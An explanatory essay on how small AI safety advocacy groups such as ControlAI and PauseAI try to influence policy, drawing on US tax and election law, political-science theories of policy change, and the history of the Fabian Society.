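# How small advocacy groups influence AI policy

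## Small advocacy groups and the making of AI policy

An advocacy group tries to change what governments or companies do without holding office itself. Most such groups are small, but some of the small ones try to change the policy of a whole country by publishing research, drafting laws and building relationships with the officials who make decisions. In recent years, a community of such groups has formed around artificial intelligence. These groups, called AI safety organisations, work mainly to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI through research, advocacy or both. They worry about AI systems escaping human control, people using AI to engineer pandemics, and governments using AI to entrench authoritarian rule, among other risks.

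These groups disagree on the remedy. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two American groups, backed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents. ControlAI, which began its campaign among British lawmakers, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. PauseAI, a network of protest groups, wants development of smarter-than-human systems to stop until someone knows how to make them safe. All of them compete with much larger interests for officials' time. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a directory of the people and bodies involved, lists safety groups beside AI developers, chipmakers, venture-capital firms, unions and universities.

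### What makes a group small and committed

"Small" here refers mainly to the number of people involved. The guide *AI safety advocacy*, from 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take up such careers, describes the field as growing but still niche, with few jobs. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on all its staff and activities, according to Joseph Miller, who runs it, and in mid-2026 it had no money secured beyond June. Members of such groups are committed in the sense that they share a fairly exact view of one problem, put it ahead of other causes and carry on after defeats that would lead a less interested group to move on.

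A trade association may also have a small office and a few lobbyists, but companies pay for it and it represents their commercial interests. Officials listen partly because those companies employ people and hold information that regulators need. A political party runs candidates, and needs a position on everything from pensions to defence to win. A mass movement relies on having enough people to fill streets, stop work or swing votes. The National Walkout to Freeze AI, on 20 October 2026, was an attempt at a mass movement. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the sign-up page of the organiser, Irreplaceable, listed National Nurses United, Women's March and the Sunrise Movement among the partners, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered one of the rallies. By contrast, the march that PauseAI UK calls the largest AI protest in the world,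 held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

Some groups are hard to classify as small or as independent of industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political groups in the field, reports that the AI developer Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, which supports election candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Public First is certainly not small in funding, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether a group with that donor is a safety organisation or a part of the industry with an unusual view of regulation.

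### The types of organisation

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the University of Oxford, is a research institute, so it produces knowledge first and advice second. Its researchers mainly work on papers and seminars, and occasionally brief politicians. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes quickfire briefings they gave to members of both Houses on how Britain can secure its own access to the most advanced AI. This topic is closer to what politicians already have reason to care about than AI catastrophe is.

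Think tanks work more directly with policymakers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, which covers biological risks as well as AI, develops proposals on extreme risks and takes them to British officials who know its staff. A week's work is more likely to produce a short memo or a reply to a government consultation than a journal article.

Some groups run fellowships that prepare people for jobs in AI policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, runs one. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a computer scientist who had been an engineer at Intel and another fellow with experience in the US Senate. Fellows in such programmes typically spend their week writing about a policy problem, discussing it with a mentor and meeting possible employers. Any influence comes years later, through the jobs that former fellows hold.

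ControlAI is a lobbying group whose work consists largely of meetings. Its staff began briefing British lawmakers in November 2024. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), by March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, or about four a week, and more than 90 US congressional offices.

Protest groups such as PauseAI UK depend on volunteers. *National Groups*, PauseAI's manual for new branches, describes their routine work as handing out flyers, running workshops, contacting journalists and lobbying. Marches are rarer, though the group held another in London in the autumn of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put attendance in the hundreds. PauseAI's American branch asks local group leaders to volunteer five to ten hours a week.

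Finally, the staff of election committees like Public First choose races, study polls and buy advertising in the weeks before a vote. Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, according to its own figures, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

### Inside and outside strategies

Groups that follow an inside strategy seek influence by working directly with officials, legislators, staff and experts, mostly out of public view. (The Fabian Society, a British socialist group, practised an early version called permeation.) The method works because legislators and their aides cover many subjects with little time, so they rely on people they trust to explain a problem and suggest wording. One adviser told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." However, advisers who want to keep that trust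 and get another meeting have a reason to ask for things the official can already imagine granting.

An outside strategy uses public pressure, such as campaigns, protests, media work and votes, to make it politically harder for officials to refuse a group's demands. Small groups often lack the numbers to do this alone and have to work with allies. In 2025, when members of Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, safety groups opposed it alongside child-safety advocates, artists and state officials, and the proposal failed. The danger of an outside strategy is that it can alienate officials, which can also hurt other groups. 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can cause other groups to lose access to an office.

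Many organisations mix the two. ControlAI briefs legislators in person and gives the public a tool for emailing them. British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that the emails alone produced perhaps five to ten signatures on the group's campaign statement, which 125 parliamentarians had signed by May 2026. Most of the recruiting therefore happened in meetings. But the article's data come largely from ControlAI, and counting only the signatures that emails produced directly may miss cases where they made a later meeting easier. ControlAI's staff recall in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, introductions from colleagues and messages from constituents began to reinforce each other.

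### What American law allows

In the United States, a group's choice of tax status limits the strategies it can use. Many research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a paper for Congress's research service, explains that a charity may not take part in election campaigns and that lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. Lobbying here means pressing legislators about legislation, or urging the public to press them. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony a legislature has officially requested, and contact with executive agencies about matters other than legislation. A think tank can therefore spend its entire budget on changing policy while doing very little that counts as lobbying.

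By default the IRS, the federal tax authority, judges what is "substantial" case by case, considering both the money spent and the hours worked by staff and volunteers. A charity may instead choose a numerical limit. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the allowance is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 spent on the charity's exempt purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000). Only a quarter of that, $62,500, may go on appeals to the public. A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and if it overspends persistently it can lose its exemption. Churches and private foundations cannot use this test, and Chung cites a 2012 finding that fewer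 than 2 per cent of eligible charities had chosen it. Most charities therefore work under the vaguer default standard, which may make some of them more cautious about lobbying than they need to be.

A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) has far more freedom to engage in politics. According to the IRS, it may make lobbying its primary activity, and it may do some election work as long as that is not its primary activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions.

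A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election and may accept no more than $5,000 a year from an individual. The difference dates from 2010, when federal courts reasoned that spending independent of a candidate carries no risk of corruption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). Companies and unions may give to super PACs, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not, according to the Federal Election Commission's guidance *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

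Groups that want to do several of these things set up separate legal entities. The Center for AI Safety has a separate Action Fund for advocacy. Public First combines its nonprofit with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Super PACs must publish their donors' names but nonprofits generally don't have to, so when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public record may name the nonprofit but not its donors.

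### How a proposal becomes policy

In the US Congress a member introduces a bill, a committee may hold hearings and rewrite it, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president signs or vetoes it. Most bills never leave committee. Outsiders have the best chance of influencing legislation by working with the aides who draft it, or by persuading members to attach a measure to a big annual bill, such as the one authorising defence programmes. American state legislatures work in much the same way, often faster and with fewer staff, and the governor has a veto. In California an outside organisation can act as a bill's official sponsor, as the Secure AI Project did for SB 53. In the United Kingdom ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, so a bill they dislike rarely passes. Outsiders answer government consultations, give evidence to select committees and brief MPs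 or peers who might propose amendments. In the European Union the Commission drafts nearly all laws, and then the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend them and must agree. Outsiders can respond to the Commission's consultations early on, and later approach the members of the Parliament who negotiate the text. Once a law is in force, they can also try to influence standards and guidance. PauseAI UK arranged a conference in the European Parliament with Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, after that law had passed.

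An opponent can stop a bill by defeating it at any one of these stages, and 80,000 Hours says there can be as many as a dozen chances to do so. This gives an advantage to a bill's opponents, who in AI policy have often been the companies, though safety groups had the same advantage when they fought the moratorium.

### Four meanings of influence

People who say a group has influence may mean any of four things. Access means that decision-makers meet the group and listen to it. Attention means that decision-makers, the press or the public discuss its subject. An adopted policy is a law, regulation or binding decision that the group wanted. An effect in the world is a resulting change in what happens, which for AI safety organisations would ultimately be a lower chance of severe harm.

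ControlAI has mostly gained access to lawmakers and attention for its cause. According to its *2025 Impact report*, its staff briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and prompted two debates in the House of Lords. The campaign has also drawn press coverage. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported on Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the Lords, who was leading the campaign there. By then, more than 110 British lawmakers had put their names to the view that superintelligence threatens national security, though this does not commit them to vote for any measure. Supporters have also proposed an amendment to that effect, which Parliament has not passed. ControlAI says it now wants to move faster from awareness to policy action.

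SB 53 has been adopted, but it is much harder to establish whether it has had any effect. Developers might become more careful because they must publish their protocols, or they might publish what they were already doing. Pressure can also change a company's behavior without a law, though the change may not last. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the use of the company's AI for military targeting, and Google stopped the work. It has since announced that the US government may use its models for "all lawful purposes".

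Access is the easiest of the four to count, so it features heavily in the groups' reports to their supporters. An adopted policy is easy to verify, but several parties usually claim credit for it. Besides its advocates, SB 53 had a determined author in state senator Scott Wiener, a template from an expert panel appointed by the governor, and months of bargaining with the industry. Judging what the advocates added requires estimating what would have happened without their work. The evidence on small groups, in AI and in older causes, therefore has to show whether their work changed which policies governments adopted, and whether those policies then changed what happened.

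## Theories of how policy changes

Estimating what would have happened without a group's work requires some idea of how policy usually changes. Political scientists and economists have developed several theories of this by studying subjects such as tobacco, whaling and arms control. The theories differ on what keeps policy the same, and therefore on what a group with expertise but little money can do to change it. Applying them to AI is mostly inference.

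### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon based his 1984 theory on an older account of how organisations make decisions. In that account, problems, remedies and occasions for deciding exist side by side, and people don't start with a problem and then look for the best remedy. Some remedies are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a 1972 phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

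Kingdon divided the policy process into three streams: the conditions that officials regard as problems, the proposals that specialists draft and refine, and the politics of elections, governments and public mood. Major change needs all three to come together in a policy window. A window can open when a new government takes office or after a focusing event, which is a shock, such as an air crash or an oil spill, that draws attention to a problem. The AI incidents of 2026 may qualify as focusing events. Officials' attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution, so Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that specialists may have to produce solutions in advance. They add that most windows close before any major policy change happens.

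This is fairly good news for a small group, because updating a draft bill costs little and a rich opponent can't easily keep a disaster out of the news. But a group could do everything right for ten years and still have no results, and a funder would find it hard to tell that group from one whose work was useless.

The theory is also rather hard to refute, because almost any law, once passed, can be described as three streams meeting. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that the theory's flexible concepts explain its popularity but are also its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. Khan, Smith and Meyer argue that Kingdon gave too little room to the media, public opinion and social movements, and they add a fourth, "social" stream. Without something like it, the theory offers little guidance to a group deciding whether to hold a march.

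### Long stability, sudden change

The American political scientists Baumgartner and Jones observe that most policies follow a routine most of the time, but dramatic changes still occur regularly. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. A small circle of officials and interested parties can control a policy as long as everyone else regards it as a technical matter. If someone persuades outsiders to see it as, say, a question of children's safety, new people and institutions get involved. Advocates can also look for a friendlier institution, which political scientists call venue shopping. Baumgartner and Jones write that most of the activity in American tobacco policy came from novel legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Others copied them, and a local decision led to national change.

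The other part of the explanation is friction. Where many bodies must approve a law, pressure for change may have no visible effect until it is strong enough to get past all of them, and then policy changes a lot at once. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) compared policymaking data from institutions with differing amounts of friction and concluded that friction accounts for most of the pattern in their output.

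A small group that accepts this theory should look for one place where a few sympathetic officials can act, and win a policy there that other places can copy. For an AI safety organisation, a single American state would be a sensible target. But the organisation's opponents can choose where to fight too. Companies that lose in the states can ask Congress to override state law with federal law, which is called preemption, and a sudden national change could then undo several local victories.

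Kingdon's theory and this one both rely heavily on shocks, so people applying them may give too much credit to whichever group was most active after one. In *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, Nohrstedt notes that researchers commonly attribute change after a crisis to people strategically pursuing aims they already had. He proposes that such change is less deliberate. If he is right, some groups that seem to have exploited a crisis skilfully were lucky.

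### Coalitions and their beliefs

Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework puts more weight on lasting disagreement. In the version by Sabatier and Weible, rival coalitions, each with its own beliefs and resources, compete to influence policy in an area while brokers look for compromises. Events outside the area, such as a change in public opinion or in the governing coalition, can shift the balance of power among the rival coalitions.

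Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as how far to trust governments over markets. Policy core beliefs apply to the whole policy area. An AI example would be the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should restrain its developers. Secondary beliefs are narrower, such as how large a developer must be before it has to report incidents. People use these beliefs to filter new information, so evidence is more likely to change their minds about details than about the main question. Weible and Nohrstedt also describe a "devil shift", a tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are.

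According to this theory, a research report will rarely change an opponent's mind, but it may help allies argue their case or help a broker find terms that both sides can accept. A small group would gain most by joining a larger coalition and waiting for outside events to strengthen that coalition.

It is unclear whether the members of a coalition need to share core beliefs. The IPPA, an international association of policy scholars, says research on the framework's hypotheses has produced mixed results. The question matters for AI safety organisations because the artists and child-safety advocates who joined them in opposing the proposed moratorium of 2025 had their own reasons, and may not join a campaign for a bill about losing control of AI systems.

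### Epistemic communities

Experts can also influence policy when officials are unsure what they want. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Officials facing a complex problem, often after a shock, turn to such a network to learn what causes the problem, what each option would do, and sometimes what their own interests are. The experts' advice narrows the options that officials consider. If members of the network then take posts in government, their influence can outlast the original crisis.

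The cases Haas introduces, which include ozone protection, nuclear arms control and the management of whaling, suggest that a small network can have a lot of influence without money or votes. This is perhaps the most attractive of the theories for AI safety organisations, since officials are uncertain about AI and these organisations have expertise to offer.

However, Haas's definition is demanding. He argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. An organisation that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe has some incentive to carry on. Haas also reports that politics tends to settle the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, and AI researchers disagree openly about how likely a catastrophe is. Earlier studies of American policy,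 he reports, found that scientists had only slight and passing influence. Officials may also consult experts only to justify a decision they have already made.

Experts may not need to agree on everything to influence policy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who promoted nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against shared rivals. Nobody has established how much common ground is enough. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that the concept of epistemic communities had evolved little since 1992 and that most of the research consisted of single case studies with a narrow focus on scientists. Researchers who pick cases where experts were prominent will tend to find that experts mattered.

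### Who finds it easy to organise

None of this explains why some interests have organisations and others don't. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Olson (2008) explains in *Collective action* that people in a large group gain from a shared benefit whether or not they help to secure it, and that one person's effort can't secure it anyway, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. According to the political economist Ostrom, this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made exceptions for very small groups, groups whose members are coerced into contributing, and groups that can offer their members a private reward.

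A hypothetical example illustrates how strong the effect can be. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $100 million each and would be worth $10 each to 100 million people. In total, the public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. Yet a company should be willing to pay up to $5 million to lower the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points, while a citizen who could somehow raise it by as much should pay no more than 50 cents.

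In Olson's argument, "small" refers to the number of people or firms that stand to benefit, not the size of an organisation's staff. PauseAI UK is a small organisation, but the people it hopes to protect, many of them not yet born, make up about the largest group possible. By this argument, the developers have the advantage because they are few, rich and directly affected.

AI developers' advantage in organising is smaller than it first appears. They compete with one another, and one of them may welcome a rule that burdens its rivals more. Anthropic's gift to Public First shows that the industry's money doesn't all go to one side. The benefits of faster AI progress are also partly diffuse. Patients who would gain from getting a medicine earlier, for example, are no better organised than people who would gain from safer AI systems.

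A more basic problem for a simple reading of Olson is that safety groups exist at all. One explanation is that some people give for moral reasons. Another, which fits his theory, is that a few wealthy donors care enough to cover the full cost whether or not anyone else contributes. Fellowships also act as private rewards, because only participants get the training and contacts. If a handful of donors sustain the field, one of them changing their mind could affect it more than the views of millions of beneficiaries.

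### Two models of lobbying

When both sides have organised, economists often model their conflict as a contest where each side spends resources to win a prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes a version with two political parties, in which a party that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If neither spends anything, each has an even chance.

A group that spends 1 unit against an opponent's 10 therefore wins 1/11 of the time, or about 9 per cent. If it spends 2 units, its chance rises to 2/12, or about 17 per cent. The same extra unit would add less than one percentage point to the richer side's chance. The poorer side should thus not give up just because it is outspent, and the second unit is worth spending if it values victory at more than about 13 units. But if the opponent responds by doubling its own spending to 20, the group's chance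 falls back to 2/22, or about 9 per cent, and both sides have wasted the extra money.

These percentages depend on the formula. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show that the ratio form can be derived from several different sets of assumptions, which gives it theoretical support but doesn't show that legislatures work this way. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that success may instead depend on the difference between the two sides' spending, which gives a logistic curve. With an arbitrary but moderate setting for that curve, 1/(1 + *e*^(0.5(*y* − *x*))), where *x* is the group's spending and *y* its opponent's, a group that spends 1 against 10 wins about 1 per cent of the time. Doubling its spending raises that to just under 2 per cent, so the group would do better to work on a different issue.

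*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying is not mainly a way to buy or change votes. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, whose votes they have little reason to buy. Legislators also give plenty of access to groups that have few votes or donations to offer, such as the Center for Science in the Public Interest.

Hall and Deardorff's alternative starts from legislators' shortage of time. A senator may care about AI, farming and health care, but when her staff work on one, they have less time for the others. A lobbyist who specialises in AI can supply analysis, draft text, and information about which colleagues are undecided. The senator's preferences stay the same, but she can do more to act on them. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy.

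The effect of a group's help depends on its form. If a group writes a speech that a senator was going to give anyway, her staff may spend most of the saved time on other issues, such as health care. If it brings her a good idea for an amendment, an aide has to set aside other work to develop it, so the office adds its own effort to the group's. Hall and Deardorff compare the second case to a matching grant and consider it more realistic. They expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies, especially productive ones such as committee leaders, and to leave opponents alone. Persuading undecided legislators makes sense only when their preferences are weak, a public vote is likely and its outcome is in doubt.

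The two models imply different uses for one more employee. Under the contest model, lobbying a bill's sponsor is wasted effort because her vote is already safe. The group should choose fights where opponents spend little, and consider whether they would match its added effort. Under the subsidy model, the new employee should help the sponsor, probably with drafting. A company's ten lobbyists would be helping the bill's opponents and would not directly cancel that work. The subsidy model could hold while a bill is being prepared, and the contest model before a close vote.

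The subsidy model implies better prospects for small expert groups, though Hall and Deardorff deny that such groups offset the influence of business, which has the resources to subsidise legislators far more. The model also applies only when a legislator already supports what the group wants. Otherwise the group must first persuade someone, as ControlAI does when it briefs lawmakers who have no settled view on superintelligence.

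Hall and Deardorff also use their model to suggest how public pressure affects legislators. When constituents start to care about an issue, legislators who support their position work harder for it, those who oppose it keep voting the same way but put less effort into opposing it, and only those in the middle are likely to change their votes. A campaign that changed no votes might therefore still have had an effect.

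### The Overton window

Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed what he called the Window of Political Possibilities in the mid-1990s, according to the Center's *What Is the Overton Window*. The window is the range of policies that politicians believe they can support and still win re-election. The Center says the window moves when ideas change in society, and that politicians follow. Its example is the decades of advocacy against drunk driving that led to tough penalties in all 50 states. Overton's theory resembles Friedrich Hayek's earlier theory that intellectuals shape what the public will later accept.

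Overton's practical advice is close to the opposite of Hall and Deardorff's. *A political strategy that works*, an admirer's opinion column in the Tribune, reports that he considered meeting politicians a waste of time and preferred to meet donors and voters.

The Overton window is a useful description, since politicians do avoid some proposals because they fear voters, but it is a weak theory. Observers usually infer the window's edges from what politicians dare to support, then use those edges to explain what politicians support. The theory also doesn't specify how much advocacy would move the window, or how fast. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* points out that politicians sometimes advocate things outside the accepted range and prosper. And on many technical questions, such as the deadline for reporting an AI incident, most voters have no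 opinion that could constrain politicians. Lehman, writing as the Mackinac Center's president in *The Overton Window*, concedes that the concept is imperfect and doesn't describe everything.

### Predictions to test

These theories lead to different expectations about the record of small groups:

- Laws that pass soon after a shock mostly reuse proposals that someone drafted before it. If legislators usually start from scratch, Kingdon's followers have overrated preparation.
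- New laws come in bursts and copy the first successful one. Steady, unrelated changes would count against Baumgartner and Jones.
- Opponents give way on details and rarely on the main question. Frequent conversions would count against Sabatier's framework.
- Governments follow experts more closely when the experts agree. If agreement makes no difference, Haas is wrong about where their influence comes from.
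- Groups that defend diffuse interests live on a few large donors or on private rewards to members. A group that lived on small gifts from self-interested beneficiaries would be evidence against Olson.
- The side that spends more wins more often, roughly in line with its share of the spending. If heavily outspent groups win about as often as their opponents, the simple contest model fails.
- Help from a group makes sympathetic legislators more active and changes few votes. If lobbying mostly works by converting the undecided, Hall and Deardorff are wrong.
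- Public opinion moves before politicians do. If politicians regularly adopt a policy first and voters come round later, Overton had the order backwards.

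## The Fabian Society and gradual reform in Britain

The Fabian Society offers an early test of these theories. It began in London in January 1884 with few members and hardly any money, and hoped to change national policy. Its founders had left the Fellowship of the New Life, a club for moral self-improvement, because they preferred politics. They named the Society after Fabius, a Roman general famous for delaying battle, since they meant to bring in socialism gradually. But the playwright George Bernard Shaw, an early member, recalled that they were still talking about revolution in 1885.

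Edward Pease, one of the founders, was later the Society's secretary for 25 years. His book *The History of the Fabian Society* (1916) records that the 20 or so founders had added about 67 members by June 1886, and that receipts for the year to March 1886 were just under £36. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2018), an essay on Pease's history, puts those receipts at about £3,500 in modern money. That is a small fraction of what PauseAI UK spends. Most members were civil servants or clerks. By the summer of 1885 the membership included the orator Annie Besant, Shaw and Sidney Webb, a Colonial Office official who knew far more economics and statistics than anyone else in the Society. Pease thought the Society succeeded chiefly because it was lucky enough to attract such people.

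### Tracts, lectures and a school

Webb's *Facts for Socialists* (1887) set the pattern for the Society's tracts. He collected quotations and figures from respected economists and statisticians to show that most of the wealth produced each year went to a small part of the population. Webb used authorities that his opponents already accepted, while other socialists claimed to have a science of their own, based on Marx. Pease calls *Facts for Socialists* perhaps the most effective socialist tract ever published in England, and it had reached its eleventh edition by 1915. *Facts for Londoners* (1889) covered the city's water, docks, housing and schools in 55 pages, for sixpence. The Fabians had to find these figures one by one, often in unpublished sources, so for a time they had little competition.

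In the year to March 1889, the Society distributed 6,500 tracts, and 31 of its lecturers reported giving 721 lectures, or about 23 each. Most of the audiences were at London clubs for working men on the Radical, or left, wing of the Liberal Party. The lectures also trained the speakers. Shaw said he lectured every Sunday on some subject he wanted to teach himself.

*Fabian Essays in Socialism*, which Shaw edited, began as seven of these lectures and came out in December 1889. Courtemanche reports in *On the Publication of Fabian Essays in Socialism, December 1889* that the first thousand copies sold out instantly. *How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)* (2025), an essay written for effective altruists, gives a circulation of 27,000 within a year and a half.

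Pease credited the book's success to its plain language and its British, non-Marxist argument. Margaret Cole, a Fabian who wrote a history of the Society in 1961, thought timing also helped, because trade unions were looking for a socialist policy after their victory in the London dock strike of 1889. In her account, the Fabians had a proposal ready when something like Kingdon's policy window opened. A reviewer in 1891 described the book as "the outcome of a common wave of thought". If so, someone else would probably have written a similar book before long.

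The Society's London membership grew from 173 in 1890 to 640 in 1893. Membership elsewhere rose from about 350 in 1891 to about 1,300 in 1892. The *Essays* and a popular lecture tour helped, as did the rise in northern England of ethical socialism, which treated socialism as a moral way of life. Many of the new members wanted a workers' party, but Webb did not.

F. Lawson Dodd, a dentist, later proposed the summer schools, and the first opened in August 1907 in an unfurnished house in Llanbedr, Wales. Students paid 35 shillings a week, and some slept outdoors. The first school made a profit of £200, and 2,000 people attended in the first four years. In Olson's terms, the schools were a private reward for members.

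The Society's largest windfall was a bequest from Henry Hutchinson, a member who killed himself. The usual figure is £20,000, more than 500 times the Society's receipts in 1885–86. According to Courtemanche, Hutchinson left the money explicitly for socialist "propaganda". Sidney Webb and his wife Beatrice, a social researcher, used it to found the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1895. They argued that the bequest could pay for the teaching of any economic doctrine, because economics would support socialist conclusions once it was properly scientific.

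The LSE is the clearest example of something that exists because of the Fabians, but it is less clear whether it advanced their policies. *How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)* argues that it did, by training civil servants and future leaders, but does not show that these graduates governed differently because of what they learned there. From 1931 the School's professors included Friedrich Hayek, one of the best-known critics of socialism.

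### Two kinds of permeation

The Fabians called their method of gaining influence permeation, but they disagreed about what it meant. According to Bevir's *Fabianism, Permeation and Independent Labour*, Webb meant giving expert advice to a political elite, with no need for a new party, while Shaw meant drawing Radicals out of the Liberal Party and towards an independent party.

Webb's version followed from his view that there was no class war. If socialism was simply the efficient way to organise society, intelligent leaders of any party would accept it once someone explained it to them. He believed that nothing happened in England without the consent of a practical, intellectual class in London "not 2000 in number". In practice, his method had four steps:

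1. Research a problem and work out a remedy, preferably as a draft law.
2. Give it to the people who can act on it. Webb sent an Eight Hours Bill to one of the Liberal Party's managers, and a tract on leasehold reform to every Liberal MP just before a debate on it.
3. If they take no notice, join their local party associations and pass resolutions there, so that the request seems to come from their own supporters.
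4. Follow up, so that the resolution does not remain on paper. Cole considered this essential to permeation.

Webb added the third step in the late 1880s, after he began complaining that Liberal leaders were not listening. His example was John Morley, the Liberal MP for Newcastle, who was sympathetic but said he could not look into social questions because his constituents were not interested in them. Webb told Pease that if Fabians got ward meetings in Newcastle to pass resolutions, Morley would take the subject up. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of how lobbyists and constituents make a sympathetic legislator more active. Even Webb's inside strategy, then, came to need some outside pressure.

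Shaw believed in a class struggle and thought the Liberal Party belonged to the owners of property. He wanted socialists to join Radical clubs and associations and convert the workers in them. The converts would then ask their leaders for socialist measures, the leaders would refuse, and the party would split, with one part joining the Conservatives and the other joining the socialists in a new party. Shaw therefore saw a Liberal leader's refusal as a sign that the plan was working, while Webb saw it as a failure.

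Webb and Shaw could work together in London politics because the new London County Council had no Liberal Party, only Progressives and Moderates, and both men could support the Progressives. Before the council's first election in 1889, the Society circulated a list of questions for candidates. Pease says a large majority of the winners had agreed with the Society's programme. ControlAI's campaign statement works similarly, and both have the same weakness as evidence of influence, since politicians may sign up to something they already believed.

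In 1892 Shaw told the Society's first annual conference that the game of permeation was "played out", because the Radicals had been won over and their leaders never would be. Webb opposed a new party but was losing patience with the Liberals, who took office that year but did not carry out their programme. In 1893 he and Shaw wrote a manifesto, *To Your Tents, O Israel*, which told workers to leave the Liberals, raise £30,000 and run fifty candidates with trade union backing.

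The unions did not provide the money. Ministers who had been friendly to the Fabians resented the attack, and some Liberal members resigned from the Society. Pease wrote that the simple policy of permeating the Liberal Party ended around this time. The Fabians had lost much of their access to the Liberals before a new party was strong enough to make up for the loss. Beatrice Webb later called the manifesto a mistake.

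### Which reforms did the Fabians cause?

Admirers of the Fabians often begin with *The True Radical Programme*, an 1887 tract whose demands included votes for all adults, pay for MPs, an eight-hour day, taxes on unearned income and nationalised railways. Alexander notes that the Fabians considered these demands more radical than anyone else's, and says "they got them all".

Britain eventually adopted most of the list, but this took decades and involved many other people. MPs received salaries in 1911, women could vote on the same terms as men from 1928, and the railways became public property in 1948. Several of the demands were also older than the Society. A reader of *How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)* pointed out that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had called in Parliament for women's suffrage before the Fabians existed. The author replied that Mill had been unable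 to implement the idea. That is true, but it supports crediting the Fabians only if they were the ones who implemented it.

Pease denied that Fabian advocacy had caused British towns to take over their gas and water supplies. He called this belief, held chiefly by Americans, a legend and "very far from the truth", because the large provincial towns had acted for their own practical reasons. His denial is good evidence because he had an incentive to claim the credit, but other claims about Fabian influence need more checking.

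Parliament passed two education acts, which popular accounts tend to merge. The Education Act 1902 abolished elected school boards in England and Wales outside London and gave their work to county and borough councils. A separate act in 1903 dealt with London. *Permeating politics*, Downing's article for the Society, refers to a "London Education Act" of 1902. It reports that the Fabians publicly claimed credit for amendments to this act and for its "unsectarian demands", and that critics on the left and right denounced this as "Tory Fabianism" because a Conservative government had passed the act.

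*How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)* repeats the mistaken date and says the Fabians had so much influence that commentators called it Tory Fabianism. Downing describes the phrase as an accusation about the company the Fabians kept, not a measure of what they achieved. Ramsay MacDonald, a former Fabian who became Britain's first Labour prime minister, thought the episode showed how useless the Society's experts were as political guides.

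The Society had a plan ready in a 1901 tract, *The Education Muddle and the Way Out*, and its leaders were willing to work with Conservatives, so it plausibly influenced some details. To establish this, a historian would have to compare the tract with successive drafts of each bill and check whether ministers already intended the same changes, because the Fabians' own claim of credit is not enough evidence.

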